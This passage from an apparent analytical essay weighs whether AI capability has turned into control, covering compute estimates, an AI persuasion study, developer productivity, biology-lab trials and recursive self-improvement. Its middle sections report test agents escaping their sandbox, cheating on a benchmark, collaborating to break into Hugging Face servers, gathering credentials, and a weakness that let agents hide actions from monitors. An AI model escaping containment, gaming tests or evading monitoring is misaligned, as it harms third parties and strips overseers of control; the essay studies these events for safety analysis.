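10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.6 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is somewhat more than GPT-4 needed. Chips as fast as a brain are useful because a company can afford thousands of them, which together can do many lifetimes of computation in a few months. A single chip would take more than 600 years, as would Roadrunner.

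Training compute doesn't explain everything, however. Ability didn't jump at 10^24 FLOP or any other biological figure. GPT-4 was trained with twenty lifetimes of compute and had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and ability has risen fairly steadily since. More training compute doesn't always produce a better model either. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had found better ways to use computation after the main stage of training. Data also mattered. Hanson had asked Moravec where the terabytes of knowledge would come from. They came from text that people had put on the internet for other reasons, and Roadrunner's owners would have had much less of it in 2008.

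The match between hardware and ability may also be a coincidence. The estimates cover such a wide range, and there are so many ways to choose the machine, that some crossing would fall close to almost any date. The fastest supercomputer had passed 10^13 FLOP/s by 2002, while no single Nvidia chip has yet reached 10^17. The pairing of the H100 with ChatGPT is striking only because we picked 10^15 and one chip after knowing what happened. Moravec did choose his threshold in advance, but he expected machines to rival people around 2050, decades after the hardware was available. He also expected robots to get there by first learning to see and move, whereas language models started with language.

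A common cause is still more likely than coincidence. As computing got cheaper, ordinary buyers could afford fast chips, and AI companies could afford enough of them to train on trillions of words. This would have happened whether the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s or 10^17, so the timing gives us little reason to prefer one estimate over another.

A threshold might still exist for the abilities that machines lack. Christiano expected the brain to be close to the most efficient design for at least some tasks. Seeing and moving are good candidates, since animals have been evolving those skills for hundreds of millions of years. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots sold since 2025, performs about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. If robots with that much computing power on board learn to do housework, a threshold far above 10^15 will look unlikely. If they keep failing even after training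 on plenty of data, the higher estimates of the brain's computing capacity will be worth reconsidering.

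## Whether ability has turned into control in AI systems so far

Arguments about whether capable machines would gain control have mostly relied on comparisons with gorillas, Go players and early farmers. Experiments and incidents since 2025 provide more direct evidence.

- **Ability:** working out what to do and doing it well.
- **Access:** being able to operate the computers, accounts and machines through which things get done.
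- **Energy and materials:** chips and electricity to keep running, and whatever else the plan uses up.
- **Human cooperation, or a way to do without it:** people who carry out the plan, permit it or at least fail to stop it.

### Persuading strangers

A machine that can persuade people can use that ability to gain their cooperation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people, in a project of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an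 AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

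The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

The AI's lead came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and pace. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. So the AI argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world, but much faster. That is closer to Vinge's "weak superhumanity" than to a better kind of mind.

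In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and a conversation with the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy survey, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

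This is strong evidence that AI has reached expert level at one skill that control might require, but weaker evidence about control itself, because the researchers chose the goal and paid people to sit through the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade. Giving away 21 pence is also a much smaller concession than handing over a laboratory. But one AI system can talk to millions of people as often as they will listen, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

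### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI systems taking access they had not been given came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

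According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages or files, and found that about 700 joined the attack. Their analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine (Fortune, 2026).

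The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they had concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

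OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This supports Russell's claim that a machine can seek power for the sake of an ordinary objective. At least one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in written reasoning that OpenAI later published. This means that not all of the models were unaware they were hacking, as Fortune (2026) had suggested in July.

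The incident also bears on Kraus's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares over whether AI agents would restrain one another or cooperate. These agents cooperated without being told to. They divided up the work, and some waited when another asked them to. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. But most of them were copies of one model taking the same test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how agents from rival companies would act.

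People took a long time to notice. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity that month, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how much it mattered. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 19 July, 54 days after the first access, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the agents' discovery. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days earlier without knowing who was behind it. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved, it learned that they had already been cancelled (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

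OpenAI then ended the incident quickly by stopping the test runs and locking away the parameters of the model mainly responsible. The agents had shown ability, gained access to servers and operated for days without human cooperation. But they ran on OpenAI's chips and electricity the whole time, so OpenAI could end the attack without first regaining control of every server.

### More code, but not many more programs

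AI has increased the amount of code programmers write far more than the number of programs they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more sets of changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

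The effect on users was smaller still. On four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks, since people still have to check the code and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how strong this limit is:

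output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × checking^−3)^(−1/3)

If code and checking both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Doubling the code while the checking stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system. But this limit comes from how people currently work. They could let an AI system check the code, or release it unchecked. Demirer and colleagues say that future models may need less review. They also warn that their figures may not apply outside software, the field where companies use AI most. Their data don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

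### Novices in a laboratory

An AI system without robots needs people to do physical work, and those people may not be skilled enough to follow its advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models of the time. Nobody gave the participants technical help.

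Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result doesn't show that AI was useless. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

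The models in the trial are more than a year old. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks, and AI systems have since become much better at long tasks on computers. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Even if newer models still can't turn a novice into a competent technician, an AI system with money could hire an experienced technician. The trial is therefore better evidence of what AI adds to an unskilled person than of what an AI system could do with skilled help.

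### Electricity, and people who can stop a training run

How much an AI system depends on large sites depends partly on the running compute it needs. Take the earlier example of 100,000 copies working at ten times human pace. At 10^15 FLOP/s for each copy at human pace, they would need about 505,000 H100 chips:

505,000 × 700 watts ≈ 350 megawatts, before cooling

That is as much as a fair-sized power station produces. It would be very hard to hide, and whoever ran the site could cut the supply. But if each copy needed only as much arithmetic as Mistral Large 4, about half a percent of 10^15 FLOP/s, the copies could run on roughly 2,500 chips and 2 megawatts, assuming memory didn't slow them down. Many ordinary data centres are bigger than that. This safeguard is therefore weaker if human-level work requires less computation.

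Companies can still halt their own systems, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it improved security, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, for 11 days according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

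Before resuming frontier AI training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, and some did, through flaws that it then fixed. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found a weakness agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every such weakness in its production safeguards, though the reviewers haven't verified this. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This account comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

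The pauses show that people can stop AI systems when they choose to, but are much weaker evidence that people could stop a system that resisted. Kraus's idea of using cheap AI systems to watch a more powerful one works only if that system can't switch off or bypass the monitoring.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

These bottlenecks might not last if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this need not lead to Good's intelligence explosion, because good ideas get harder to find as research goes on. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. In their simplest calculation, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed one:

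return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They take the first number as 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research effort has also grown about threefold. The third is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many test results. In practice, a threefold improvement in algorithms raises the index by about seven points. The second number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%:

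1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

At that strength, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, so the acceleration fades. They add that the 9% figure has been rising.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every part of the development process. If research effort still grows threefold, the first number becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors call the calculation "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

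Direct tests suggest that AI agents still find only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but gets only the low ones. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a version that people had already highly optimised and improved it only a little.

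Even a self-sustaining acceleration would increase ability first. Cunningham and colleagues say it might be confined to work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Faster progress would still give people less time to find problems like the one that OpenAI took 54 days to recognise. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might make people more likely to lose control.

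### Holding on to resources against opposition

The strongest evidence for the view that ability brings control would be an AI system that acquired resources and kept them while people tried to take them back. Such a system might keep running on computers whose owners wanted to remove it, or earn money and use it to replace the resources people cut off. How long it lasted after people responded would matter more than how many servers it reached. The nearest example so far is from early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the system its agents had been misusing, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. But OpenAI didn't yet understand what it was dealing with, and the agents lost their access once it did.

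The opposite view would gain support if AI systems became far more capable over several years while people caught nearly every unauthorised action within minutes and no system recovered what it had lost. The most useful tests would give agents a real chance to escape notice, since a system that behaves well under close watch may do so only because it is being watched. This view would also gain support if the gap between code written and software released stayed wide as the models improved.

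That gap could close because AI systems write code so good that a quick human check is enough, or because companies stop checking. Either change would appear as higher productivity in Demirer and colleagues' data, but in the second case people would have given up some control without any conflict, as the airlines in Russell's example did.
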